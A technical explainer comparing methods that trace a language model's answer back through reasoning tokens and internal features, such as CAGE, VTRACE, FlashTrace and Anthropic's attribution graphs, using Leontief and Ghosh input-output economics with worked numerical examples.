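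Scoring reasoning tokens separately can give very different results from adding them first and scoring the sum. Suppose two equally important reasoning tokens have vectors of two numbers each. The first, (2, 1), is the sum of (2, 0) from source p and (0, 1) from source s. The second, (−2, 1), is the sum of (−2, 0) from source q and (0, 1) from s. If we score the tokens separately, p accounts for two thirds of the first, q for two thirds of the second, and s for one third of each, so averaging gives each source a third. FlashTrace first adds the tokens, which gives (0, 2). Removing p's part or q's part makes this vector longer, so both score zero and s gets all the credit.

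Real vectors have thousands of numbers, so complete cancellation of this kind must be rare, though partial cancellation probably isn't. Reasoning tokens with long vectors also get more weight in the sum than their credit alone would give them. Pan and colleagues compared FlashTrace with a slower version that attributes every reasoning token separately at each hop. On the question-answering benchmark MoreHopQA, the slower version did slightly better in deletion tests but took 11.2 seconds per example, compared with 0.72 for FlashTrace.

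### VTRACE: all paths, without shares

Yuan and colleagues used VTRACE to move the police officer's cap up the ranking. Like CAGE, VTRACE sums over every path, but it does not convert the scores into shares.

The method gets its direct scores from one run of the model. For each pair of tokens, it measures how closely the direction of the earlier token's contribution matches that of the whole attention update to the later token, sets negative scores to zero, and averages over layers. Before scoring, it subtracts the average contribution of all image patches from each patch's contribution, so that a patch scores only for how it differs from the others. It does the same for prompt words, using their own average.

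VTRACE divides this table of scores by its largest entry to get a matrix Ŵ, and sums the paths:

R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + γ³Ŵ³ + ... = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I

Leo Katz introduced this kind of sum in 1953 to measure a person's status in a social network. The number γ sets the damping. At 0.5, each extra link in a path halves the path's weight. Yuan and colleagues use γ = 1, which adds no damping, because it gave the best results. When they applied the same sum to direct scores from an older method, 0.5 worked best overall, so the best γ seems to depend on which method produces the direct scores.

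Dividing the whole table by one number doesn't make its rows sum to 1, so the entries of R are not shares of anything. In the five-node example, the largest direct share is 0.8, and dividing by it multiplies every link by 1.25. A path of two links therefore grows by a factor of 1.56 and a path of three by 1.95. The totals become 0.94 for p1 and 0.71 for p2, which sum to 1.65. p1's part of that sum is 57%, up from 54%, because more of its credit comes through long paths. The ranking is still correct in this example, but with other numbers the extra weight on long paths could change it.

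VTRACE next gives every token a single score:

score = (1 + In) × Out

*Out* is the total weight of paths from the token to the part of the response under study. *In* is the total weight of paths that reach the token from everything before it. Their product covers paths that start at the token and paths that only pass through it.

In the example, p1 and p2 have an In of zero, so their score is just Out. Real prompt tokens in VTRACE have sources, though, because the model's internal representation of a question word also draws on the words and image patches before it. When a question word passes on information from a patch, both the word and the patch get credit for it. The score is therefore closer to what economists call gross output than to value added.

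The last step is to divide credit between the image and the text. VTRACE masks the image, then the prompt text, then both, and records how far the log-probability of the original response falls each time. Suppose it falls by 20 without the image, by 50 without the text and by 60 without either. Masking the image accounts for a fall of 20 if we mask it first, but only 60 − 50 = 10 if we mask it after the text. The average, 15, is the image's Shapley value, a standard measure of a contributor's share of a joint result. The text's Shapley value is the average of 50 and 60 − 20 = 40, which is 45. The image's share is therefore 15/60, so VTRACE rescales the image scores to add up to a quarter of the total.

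If either value is zero or negative, VTRACE does not change the scores. Otherwise, these masking runs alone determine the split between image and text, and the path sum determines only how the credit is divided within each.

### What happens if the tracing stops early

CAGE and VTRACE follow every path to its end, but FlashTrace stops after a set number of hops. To isolate the effect of stopping, suppose that FlashTrace used exact shares at every hop. The five-node example then goes like this:

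| | p1 | p2 | Still on r1 | Still on r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct credit | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| After one hop | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| After two hops | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |

Direct attribution assigns 0.90 of the credit to the intermediates, so ρ₀ = 0.9. The first hop takes r1 and r2 as its target, with weights of one third and two thirds. A third of the credit from this pass goes to p1, a third to p2, and a third back to r1, because r2 depends on r1. Multiplying by 0.9 gives each of them 0.30, and p2 also keeps its 0.10 from direct attribution. The second hop traces r1's 0.30 back, assigning 0.24 to p1 and 0.06 to p2.

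With one hop, p2 looks like the main source, ahead by 0.40 to 0.30. With two hops, p1 is ahead by 0.54 to 0.46. Scaling the one-hop scores to sum to 1 would still leave p2 ahead, by 57% to 43%. FlashTrace's default setting gives the same numbers as a literal reading of CAGE's equation 3 because both cover the same paths.

Stopping the recursion early loses the most credit for inputs that the model used at the start of the trace and never went back to, because that credit has to pass through the most links. In an audit, such an input could easily be an instruction or a definition that shaped everything after it.

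At least when shares are exact, the order of two inputs is certain only if the gap between them is larger than the untraced credit, since all of that credit could belong to one input. After one hop, p1's true share lies between 0.30 and 0.60, and p2's between 0.40 and 0.70. The gap between them is 0.10 and the untraced credit is 0.30, so their order could still change. It would help if researchers reported the untraced fraction next to the ranking.

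That fraction can be large. If 93% of the credit fell on reasoning tokens at each pass, as it did on the first pass in the pilot study, one hop would leave 86% untraced, and getting below half would take nine hops. The untraced fraction should be somewhat smaller in real traces, because less earlier reasoning remains to receive credit as the tracing moves toward the prompt. Pan and colleagues plotted the credit for 100 MoreHopQA questions and found that input tokens had most of it after three hops, compared with the default of one.

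They nevertheless conclude that one hop is enough, because more hops didn't improve their deletion test results. In those tests, they mask the highest-ranked prompt tokens step by step and measure how quickly the model's original response becomes improbable. The scores, where lower is better, were 0.127 with no hops, 0.128 with one, 0.130 with two and 0.133 with three. A second metric was best at one hop, but it also barely changed, from 0.209 to 0.205.

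On this benchmark, recursion made almost no difference to FlashTrace's scores, although Pan and colleagues write that direct attribution performs poorly and that one hop significantly improves it. But the traces were short. In their breakdown by length, the longest group starts at about 250 tokens.

Yuan and colleagues found that including longer paths raised the image's share of the answer's credit from 0.7% with direct scores alone to 1.6% with paths of up to two links, 6.2% with paths of up to eight, and 8.5% with all paths. Including longer paths also improved the ranking in all four of their comparisons, which covered deleting and restoring image patches and question words.

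Token-level tracing needs so many links partly because each link is short. Direct scores place 22% of a token's credit on the token immediately before it and 58% on the previous twenty, so most of the credit moves only a few words back per hop. After summing all paths, 5% of the credit falls on the token immediately before and 75% on tokens more than twenty back. A hop between sentences, as in CAGE, covers much more text, so a number of hops that is enough for a sentence-level method may be far too small for a token-level one.

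Researchers also choose the number of hops to suit the test. *DeltaTrace* compares its method with FlashTrace at three hops in tests of finding marked evidence, but mostly at one hop in deletion tests.

### Newer methods that don't sum the paths

Tang and colleagues' method, Tokengeist, applies the recursion to whole turns of a conversation. It starts from a claim in one of the model's messages and scores every sentence in the earlier turns. Each turn gets the score of its best sentence, and Tokengeist follows the three highest-scoring turns. If a turn came from the user or the system instructions, the tracing stops there. If the model wrote it, Tokengeist traces that message back in the same way, up to eight levels deep. No model generated the tool results, such as a booking record, so the tracing jumps from a tool result to the message that requested it.

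At the end, Tokengeist removes every link that scores less than 85% of the strongest link from the same turn. This gives the reader a short list of turns to check, but it can leave out a major source. In the five-node example, the rule keeps only r2 as a source of y, because r1's 0.3 is far below r2's 0.6. It keeps r1 as a source of r2 with 0.5, but removes p2, whose 0.4 is just below the cutoff. It keeps only p1 as a source of r1. The final graph therefore shows p1 as the sole origin of the answer, although p2 contributed 46%.

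Tokengeist needs only the transcript, so it can trace conversations by models whose internals are not public. Tang and colleagues used open-weight models to attribute conversations generated by GPT-4.1. The attention weights come from the open-weight model that reads the transcript, so they can only suggest what GPT-4.1 relied on. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) also uses attention weights between tokens, treating them as the capacities of a network through which credit flows toward the answer.

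*DeltaTrace* avoids recursion. It runs the model twice on the same stored response, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens masked, and divides the drop in log-probability among the tokens. The response is identical in both runs, so its tokens always get a score of zero.

The target normally includes the reasoning as well as the answer, so the method captures indirect influence without following any chain. In the ticket example, masking "children pay half" makes the "$20" in the trace less likely, and the rule gets credit for that. The scores can be negative, so they can show that a sentence made the response less likely, which CAGE can't do.

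However, the result explains the whole response. If the model writes 500 tokens on an approach that it later abandons, the prompt sentences behind those tokens get credit for them, even if those sentences had nothing to do with the final answer. A user can choose the answer alone as the target, but "children pay half" would then score close to zero, as it does under ordinary deletion.

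## How is the same sum used inside a single forward pass?

CAGE and the other recursive methods trace an answer back from one piece of text to another. But the model also goes through many intermediate steps in a forward pass, the single run over the text so far that produces the next token. Each token's vector goes through dozens of layers. In each layer, an attention step is followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network of artificial neurons that processes each token's vector separately. Both steps add their results to the vector. The vectors in the middle layers are therefore intermediates too, and researchers can trace a prediction back through them to the prompt.

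*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) made an early attempt using attention alone. It treated each attention weight as the proportion of a vector's information that comes from another vector one layer down, and assumed that half of each new vector comes from the old one at the same position. It then multiplied the proportions along each path and added up the paths, a method called attention rollout. Links run only from one layer to the next, so this amounts to multiplying the layers' tables together. The result is the part of the total-requirements matrix that connects the last layer to the prompt. In a six-layer model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural, rollout scores at the last layer had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with the effects of blanking out tokens, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. On a sentiment classifier, rollout's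 correlation with gradients was only 0.13. Rollout also ignores the MLPs. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses the method, but only to measure what passes through attention.

### A replacement model built from features

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) also includes the MLPs. Individual neurons make poor nodes because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using units called features. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as the word "digital" or a tendency to say a word beginning with D. Training penalises active features, so only about a hundred out of millions are active at a typical token.

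Let xˡ be the input from layer l and aˡ the list of feature activations there. The transcoder computes

aˡ = σ(Eˡxˡ) and ŷˡ = D¹ˡa¹ + D²ˡa² + ... + Dˡˡaˡ

where σ sets weak activations to zero, E and D are learned matrices, and ŷˡ is the estimate of the MLP's output. Features from layer 1 can contribute directly to layer 10, which is what makes the transcoder "cross-layer". In a per-layer transcoder, features contribute only to their own layer's MLP output.

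Swapping the transcoder in for the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement model's top prediction matched the original on about half of the test prompts. (These excluded easy prompts, where the original was at least 80% confident, and prompts it got wrong.)

That isn't close enough to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back, as a constant, the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's estimate. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation denominators, which rescale the model's vectors, at their values from the original run. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, although it may use a different mechanism.

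### From contributions to shares

The resulting attribution graph has four kinds of nodes: prompt tokens, active features, reconstruction errors and possible output tokens. With attention and normalisation frozen, each link is linear. A feature s contributes

a_s × w_st

to a later feature t, where a_s is its activation and w_st is a fixed weight for this prompt. The weight covers every route from s to t that doesn't go through another feature. One backward run through the frozen model gives all the links into a target, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes.

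The contributions to a feature add up exactly to its input before σ is applied. They are therefore more like invoices than CAGE's estimated scores are, at least as a description of the local replacement model. Some contributions are negative because features can suppress each other, so Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values and divide by their sum to get shares.

Suppose three sources contribute 3, 2 and −1 to a feature, for a total input of 4. Dividing each absolute value by the sum of the absolute values, 6, gives shares of one half, one third and one sixth. The third source gets a sixth of the credit even though it made the feature less active. Setting negative values to zero, as CAGE does and Ameisen and colleagues mention as an option, would make its share zero. With either method, the shares no longer show which sources made the feature less active.

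With these shares in the matrix A, the next step is familiar:

B = A + A² + A³ + ... = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Ameisen and colleagues call B the indirect influence matrix. The row for an output token gives each node's influence on that token, summed over all paths. If the graph includes several possible output tokens, they average the rows for those tokens, weighted by probability.

### Pruning the graph

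Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the main use of B is to decide which parts of the graph to show. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining link by multiplying its share by the influence of its target, and keep the top links that together account for 98% of the total score. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 links.

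In one example, the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", with the N already given, by answering "DAG". The pruned graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and go through features that promote each word's first letter.

The 80% threshold can drop sources that supply more than 20% of the prediction, because the influences overlap. In the five-node example, r1 and r2 each have an influence of 0.60 on y, p1 has 0.54 and p2 has 0.46, for a total of 2.20. The rule keeps r1, r2 and p1, which together have 79% of that total, and drops p2, which supplies 46% of the answer. Exempting sources from pruning would avoid this.

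The published pseudocode also has a mistake. It multiplies B by the list of output weights, but B has targets in its rows and output tokens feed into nothing, so every node gets an influence of zero. Putting the weights on the left of B gives the weighted average that the text describes.

Researchers have since used the formula for other purposes. In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use it to choose which features to edit when changing a fact stored in a model. The graph has no loops, so they use repeated multiplication instead of the inverse. They sum the raw scores and normalise afterwards, so their totals aren't shares. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) apply the formula with normalised shares to image-generation models, and exempt error nodes from pruning.

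### Errors as inputs of unknown origin

Error nodes have outgoing links but no incoming ones. Ameisen and colleagues write that they "pop out of nowhere". In input-output terms, they are primary inputs of unknown origin. The original MLP computed the missing part of its output ultimately from the prompt, but the features don't capture how.

Every path back from the output ends at either a prompt token or an error. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that the graph traces to prompt tokens. The completeness score gives partial credit to nodes whose direct input comes only partly from errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an average, across nodes, of the fraction of direct input that doesn't come from errors. Each node is weighted by its influence on the output, and the output itself has a weight of 1.

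If p2 in the five-node example is an error node, the replacement score is p1's share, 0.54. The fraction of direct input that doesn't come from p2 is 0.8 for r1, 0.6 for r2 and 0.9 for y. With weights of 0.6, 0.6 and 1, their weighted average is 0.79.

Ameisen and colleagues link to graphs for a prompt about how examiner interviews are available, which the model completes with "telephone". The scores were:

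| Graph | Replacement score | Completeness score | Implied steps per walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| Per-layer transcoder | 0.37 | 0.78 | 2.9 |

The last column treats the shares as a random walk back from the output. A walk stops when it reaches an error, so it steps onto an error at most once. One minus the replacement score is therefore the average number of steps onto errors per walk, and one minus the completeness score is the fraction of all steps that land on errors. Dividing the first by the second gives the average length of a walk, assuming the scores follow the definitions in Zhuo and colleagues.

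On this prompt, a step was about equally likely to land on an error in either graph, at 20% and 22%. The per-layer graph has a much lower replacement score mainly because its walks are longer and so have more chances to hit an error.

On another prompt, which asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, the cross-layer transcoder also gave shorter paths from prompt to output, averaging 2.3 links compared with 3.7 for the per-layer transcoder. One path in the per-layer graph goes through a long series of Copenhagen features that activate one another, while the cross-layer graph merges them into features at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but the original model may build up the concept over several layers. If so, the cross-layer transcoder gets part of its higher replacement score by leaving out steps the model takes.

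A high score doesn't guarantee a readable graph either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph built from all of a model's original MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0. Nothing is missing from such a graph, but its nodes are the same hard-to-interpret neurons that transcoders are meant to replace.

More recent transcoders still leave much of the influence unexplained. Zhuo and colleagues compared four ways of training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, using 100 prompts. Average replacement scores ranged from 0.577 to 0.617, and completeness scores from 0.889 to 0.902. Even with the best method, 38% of the influence came from errors. Like the credit that FlashTrace leaves untraced, this influence could reverse the order of two prompt tokens whose shares differ by less than 0.38.

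The errors can also be concentrated where an auditor most needs an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, using scrambled spelling and capitals in the request, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph couldn't show which words had led to the refusal.

Sometimes the tracing reaches its compute limit before it covers every node. Mazur and colleagues compute the incoming links of at most 1,000 nodes per graph, which takes about 40 minutes on one high-end chip. They put the influence of the remaining features into separate "truncation-error" nodes, so a reader can tell whether influence is missing because the transcoder was inaccurate or because the tracing stopped early.

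### What frozen attention leaves out

With the attention weights frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended where it did. Similarly, input-output tables record that a steelworks bought coal from a mine but not why it chose that mine.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The graph doesn't show why the model attended to that word (because it came after "Aunt"), which is the more interesting part of the computation.

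Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. The researchers found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and confirmed that they matter by changing them. They suspect that these features affect the answer by directing attention, which the graph leaves out. They write that this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

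A token that matters only because it directs attention gets no credit, and neither score detects this omission. The remaining shares still add up to one, so a graph could have a replacement score of 1.0 and still omit the reason for the answer. The replacement score does go down when the transcoder misses something, because the influence of errors goes up.

### Testing influence against ablation

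To check whether B predicts anything about the original model, Ameisen and colleagues switched off (ablated) every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. A feature's influence predicted the resulting change in the output better than its direct link to the output did, so the indirect paths added useful information. For pairs of features, the earlier feature's influence on the later one had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the relative change in the later feature's activation. Mazur and colleagues found correlations of 0.66 to 0.69 in an image model, depending on how many nodes they traced.

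The Anthropic experiments kept attention frozen during the ablations too, so they couldn't detect effects that work by changing attention. They are also an easy test for direct links, because switching off a feature changes the next one through the same fixed weights that the researchers used to draw the link. The result is therefore almost certain to agree with the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the real test is whether the graph predicts indirect effects.

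The researchers tested this more broadly by making the same small changes in the original model and the local replacement model, and comparing the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The discrepancies then compounded from layer to layer. The sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions. The researchers suspect this is partly because they froze the normalisation.

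This matters because the path sum doesn't discount a contribution for passing through many layers. Influence that starts in the early layers is therefore less certain than influence from features close to the output. A path with few links isn't necessarily more certain, since a single link in a cross-layer graph can span most of the model.

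## What counts as a primary input, and whose total should the shares divide?

The same inverse appears in supply chains, reasoning traces and graphs of a model's internal features, so the arithmetic carries over from economics. The interpretation is less secure, because some of the quantities in the matrix match much better than others:

| In an economy | In a reasoning trace | How well they match |
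|---|---|---|
| Industry | Token, sentence or turn | Well. Somebody has to choose how finely to divide either system. |
| Final demand | The answer, or the part of it under study | Well, although the researcher picks it and the economist reads it from sales figures. |
| Total-requirements matrix | Sum over all paths | Exactly. |
| Loops between industries | None, since tokens draw only on earlier ones | The trace is the simpler case. |
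| Sale from one industry to another | Estimated influence of one node on another | Partly. A buyer uses up what it buys, but later text can reuse a sentence without limit. |
| Labour and capital, entering at any stage | Prompt sentences, entering at any stage | Partly. The prompt isn't the only outside source. |

The last two rows cause most of the trouble.

### What the model adds

Suppose the ticket prompt left out the rule that children pay half, and the model assumed a discount because children often get one. CAGE would still give the prompt 100% of the credit for the "$100", because it treats the prompt as the only outside source. Some of the credit for the discount would go to sentences that don't mention a discount, so a reader couldn't tell from the shares whether the model read the rule or assumed it.

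Random sampling causes a similar problem. A token sampled early can decide which of two approaches the model takes, and CAGE credits the prompt with that choice too.

An economist would record a contribution of this kind as value added at the stage where it enters. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, most resemble capital, because somebody produced them earlier and every stage uses them without using them up. Treating them literally as capital would give them nearly all the credit, since the model can't write a word without them. Bread needs an oven just as much, but economic accounts record how much of the bread's price pays for capital, and there is no comparable price for the weights' contribution. It is more workable to count stored knowledge as an input only when it supplies content, such as a fact, that the earlier text could have supplied but didn't.

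Suppose half of r2's input in the five-node example is stored knowledge. The direct shares of r2 fall to 0.05 from p1, 0.20 from p2 and 0.25 from r1, and r1 still comes entirely from the prompt. Once we trace r1 back, r2 comes to 0.25 from p1, 0.25 from p2 and 0.50 from stored knowledge. For the answer y, this gives:

share of p1 = 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.39

share of p2 = 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.31

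share of stored knowledge = 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30

The result depends on where the knowledge enters:

| Stored knowledge supplies | p1 | p2 | Stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Half of r2's input | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Half of r1's input | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| A tenth of the input to r1, r2 and y | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

CAGE would report 0.54 and 0.46 in all four cases, because it rescales the contributions from the text to add up to 1. In the third case, where r1 is half recalled, it also gets the order wrong, because p2 is the larger source.

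Small contributions from stored knowledge add up over a long trace. If a tenth of every sentence came from stored knowledge, a random walk back from the answer would have a 10% chance of stopping at each step. A walk that needed twenty steps to reach the prompt would reach it about 12% of the time. The error nodes in Anthropic's attribution graphs stop the walk in the same way.

### Measuring the model's share

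The fractions in that table are invented, and real ones are hard to measure. A natural first attempt is to delete the earlier text and recompute the probability of the generated sentence. If the probability stays about the same, the model had presumably already learned the content.

A low score can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already knows what it says. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a passage stating correctly that a command works in an older version of pandas, a data-analysis library. The passage supports the model's answer, but a model that has already learned this can answer without it, so the passage scores low.

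Trinh and colleagues tested four attribution methods on base models and on copies they had fine-tuned (trained further) on some of the material. For Llama 3 8B, the overlap between a method's rankings for the two versions was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. They also built a dataset of 1,987 cybersecurity questions, each with three passages from the fine-tuning material and three from material the model had never seen. They conclude that the methods' scores can't distinguish the two kinds of passage.

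They treat the unstable rankings as a failure because they hold that a passage supporting the answer still contributes when the model already knows its content. That is reasonable when looking for evidence for a claim. But when tracing what the model used, it may be correct for the passage's score to fall if the model already knows the content, just as a farm's share of the bread should fall if the bakery starts growing its own wheat.

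To turn such comparisons into a share, we need to know how likely the sentence would be with neither source. Take these invented log-probabilities for one sentence:

| | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| Model that never learned the fact | −20 | −8 |
| Model that learned the fact | −6 | −4 |

The two sources together improve the log-probability by 16. The Shapley calculation that VTRACE uses for images and text assigns 7 of this to the text and 9 to stored knowledge. The remaining 4 is the distance from −4 to 0, where the sentence would be certain, and we could assign it to the random choice of tokens. The text then has 35% of the total, stored knowledge 45% and chance 20%. (Some of that chance will be harmless, such as a choice between synonyms.)

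The top row requires a version of the model that never learned the fact. Trinh and colleagues have one because they taught the fine-tuned model the material themselves. For a fact from the original training, a researcher would usually have to train another model without it, which is too expensive for an audit.

Other methods take less compute but produce labels instead of fractions. In *From Storage to Access* (2026), GPT-4o judges whether each fact that the tested model inserts during reasoning follows from the retrieved material. This method attributed over 80% of the inserted facts to the tested models' weights. Those models were trained with a method meant to bring out stored knowledge, so the figure may be much lower for ordinary traces. The labels also show only whether a fact could have come from the retrieved material. A model may have recalled a fact that also appears there, or guessed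 one that doesn't.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, look for the source of a model's answer in its internal vectors. They trained small classifiers to distinguish cases where the model had to recall a name because the passage left it out from cases where it had to read the name because it had failed to recall it in earlier tests. The best classifiers scored 0.95 to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 for classifiers that saw only the text. However, every training example had a single source, so an output of 0.7 indicates fair confidence that the name came from memory and doesn't measure how much memory contributed.

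A user could also ask the model whether its answer came from a document or its own knowledge. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that answers "Paris" when given a document and asked for the capital of France. The model reports that it used the document if the document supports the answer, and its own knowledge if the document is irrelevant. The paper considers three ways the model might produce this report: using information stored while it was answering, rereading the document, or checking the answer against its own knowledge. Only the first would make the report a record of how the model got its answer.

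A researcher who hasn't measured the fractions can still try several plausible values for each step, as in the table for the five-node example, and check whether the ranking of the prompt sentences changes.

### Dividing by the buyer's total or the seller's

All the shares so far divide a flow by the receiving node's total, but we can also divide it by the supplier's total. In the coal and steel economy, coal makes up 30% of the value of steel, and the steelworks buy 60% of the mines' coal. The 30% is a Leontief coefficient, and the 60% is a Ghosh coefficient, named after the economist who proposed a model based on such coefficients in 1958.

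Let z_ij be the sales from industry i to industry j, and x_i the gross output of i. Then

Leontief: c_ij = z_ij / x_j

Ghosh: g_ij = z_ij / x_i = c_ij × x_j / x_i

In matrix form, with x̂ for the matrix that has the gross outputs on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, this is

G = x̂⁻¹Cx̂

The inner factors cancel when we multiply G by itself, so G² = x̂⁻¹C²x̂, and likewise for every higher power. Summing the powers gives (I − G)⁻¹ = x̂⁻¹(I − C)⁻¹x̂, so we can compute either inverse from the other. Stachurski and Sargent point out that G and C also have the same spectral radius when every output is positive, so one series converges exactly when the other does.

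Economists have argued for decades about what the Ghosh version means. Leontief's model starts from final demand and works back to suppliers. Ghosh's starts from primary inputs and works forward to customers. If w lists each industry's total value added, then

xᵀ = wᵀ(I − G)⁻¹

If miners supply another $10 million of labour, this formula implies that coal output rises by $10.64 million and steel output by $6.38 million, even though steelmakers employ no more labour. Oosterhaven, in *Price re-interpretations of the basic IO quantity models*, objects that the model treats all inputs as perfect substitutes, which would allow factories to run without labour and cars without petrol. *On Math versus Econ in Input-Output Models* (Oosterhaven, 2025) gives the example of new cars without engines.

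Dietzenbacher (1997), in *In Vindication of the Ghosh Model*, proposed reading the changes as changes in price. Suppose the miners do the same work for another $10 million in wages, and every industry passes its higher costs on in full. The value of the coal then rises by $10.64 million and that of the steel by $6.38 million, with the same tonnage of each. This is plausible, and Oosterhaven gives a short proof that it is Leontief's own price model in another form. Let p be the list of prices and u the primary cost per unit of output. Leontief's price equation is

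pᵀ = pᵀC + uᵀ

Substituting C = x̂Gx̂⁻¹ and multiplying by x̂ on the right gives

pᵀx̂ = pᵀx̂G + uᵀx̂

This is Ghosh's equation, with the value of each industry's output in place of its quantity. Oosterhaven accepts the price reading but still rejects the original one. *About the reinterpretation of the Ghosh model as a price model* rejects both the argument and its conclusion, because Ghosh's model doesn't determine prices.

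The dispute over the Leontief and Ghosh models is about what would happen if the inputs changed. For a finished table of sales, both sets of coefficients correctly describe the same flows. Both can also describe a finished trace. The Leontief version gives the fraction of the answer that came from a sentence, and the Ghosh version gives the fraction of the sentence's influence that went into the answer. An auditor who asks where an answer came from needs the Leontief version. The Ghosh version also needs a total for each source, which an economist can read from the accounts. A sentence has no natural total because later text can reuse it without limit, so a method that divides by the source has to construct one.

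### FlowTracer

FlowTracer, the method in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, constructs this total by counting only influence that reaches the answer. Its purpose is to find tokens that deserve extra weight in reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for correct answers. It works as follows:

1. Average the attention weights over all heads in the middle third of the model's layers. Let W_ik be the average weight that token k puts on an earlier token i.
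2. Attach an artificial end point to the answer tokens and give it a potential h of 1. Work backward from there with h(i) = Σ W_ik h(k), summing over later tokens k. The potential h(i) is the total weight of all paths from token i to the answer.
3. Replace each weight with W′_ik = W_ik h(k)/h(i).
4. Start with 1/|Q| units of flow at each question token, where |Q| is the number of question tokens, and pass the flow forward in the proportions W′.
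5. Rank tokens by how much flow passes through them.

After step 3, each token's outgoing weights add up to 1, because Σ W_ik h(k) is h(i) by definition. Tokens with no path to the answer have a potential of zero and drop out, so flow can't end in an approach that the model abandoned.

Step 3 has the same form as the formula linking the two kinds of coefficient, g_ij = c_ij × x_j/x_i, with h in place of gross output. If the answer is the only final demand, h is gross output, because gross output solves x = Cx + d and step 2 solves the same equation with W in place of C. FlowTracer therefore converts Leontief-style coefficients into Ghosh coefficients. The paper takes step 3 from probability theory, where a similar formula, the Doob h-transform, describes a random walk given where it ends.

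In the five-node example, step 2 gives potentials of 0.54 for p1, 0.46 for p2 and 0.60 for each intermediate, which are the total requirements that CAGE would report. FlowTracer uses them to redirect the flow but then starts p1 and p2 with 0.50 each, so it ranks the intermediates and does not divide credit among the inputs. The equal start also changes the intermediates slightly, to 0.57 for r1 and 0.60 for r2. Starting with 0.54 and 0.46 would have given 0.60 for both.

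To test the ranking, the researchers had a small Qwen3 model answer 500 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They cut each response off at a random point, masked 20% of the tokens before the cut, and had the model write the rest again.

| Masked tokens | Answer changed | Correctness changed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% with the highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random 20% | 29.5% | 4.5% |
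| 20% with the lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

The method predicts this order, and the gaps are large. But the researchers report no run in which they regenerated the text without masking anything, and some answers would have changed in such a run because the model samples its tokens at random. The difference between the two columns is also odd, because it means that in 31% of all cases in the top row, one wrong answer replaced another. Many of the original answers must therefore have been wrong or unreadable (the researchers counted a response as incorrect if they couldn't extract an answer from it).

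High-flow tokens are also mostly punctuation, line breaks, operators and repeated variable names. Models seem to gather information at such points, so masking them may block a premise that the answer needs, but it may also just make the text harder to continue. In one example, a model with its high-flow tokens masked failed to recall how many pages a book had and began to repeat itself, which is consistent with either effect.

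Giving the top 40% of tokens by flow 1.5 times the usual weight in training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on five maths benchmarks from 39.4% to 43.4%. On a smaller model, the same rule raised the average from 37.1% to 39.4%, and applying it only to punctuation and other structural tokens raised it to 38.8%. But using the raw amount of flow as the weight lowered the smaller model's average to 28.7%. The paper concludes that flow is more reliable as a ranking than as a calibrated weight. The benchmark gains support only the ranking, but the drop isn't direct evidence that the amounts are wrong, because very uneven weights can disrupt training even if they are accurate.

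### Influences that count against the answer

FlowTracer uses attention weights, which are never negative, so it doesn't have to handle text that made the answer less likely. CAGE's scores can be negative, and it clips those to keep credit from cancelling and totals from becoming unstable.

Part of the instability comes from dividing by a sum that can be close to zero. Scores of 3, 2 and −4.9 add up to 0.1, which gives shares of 30, 20 and −49. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values, as in Anthropic's attribution graphs, prevents this, because no total in a trace can then exceed 1 in absolute value, even if the shares keep their signs.

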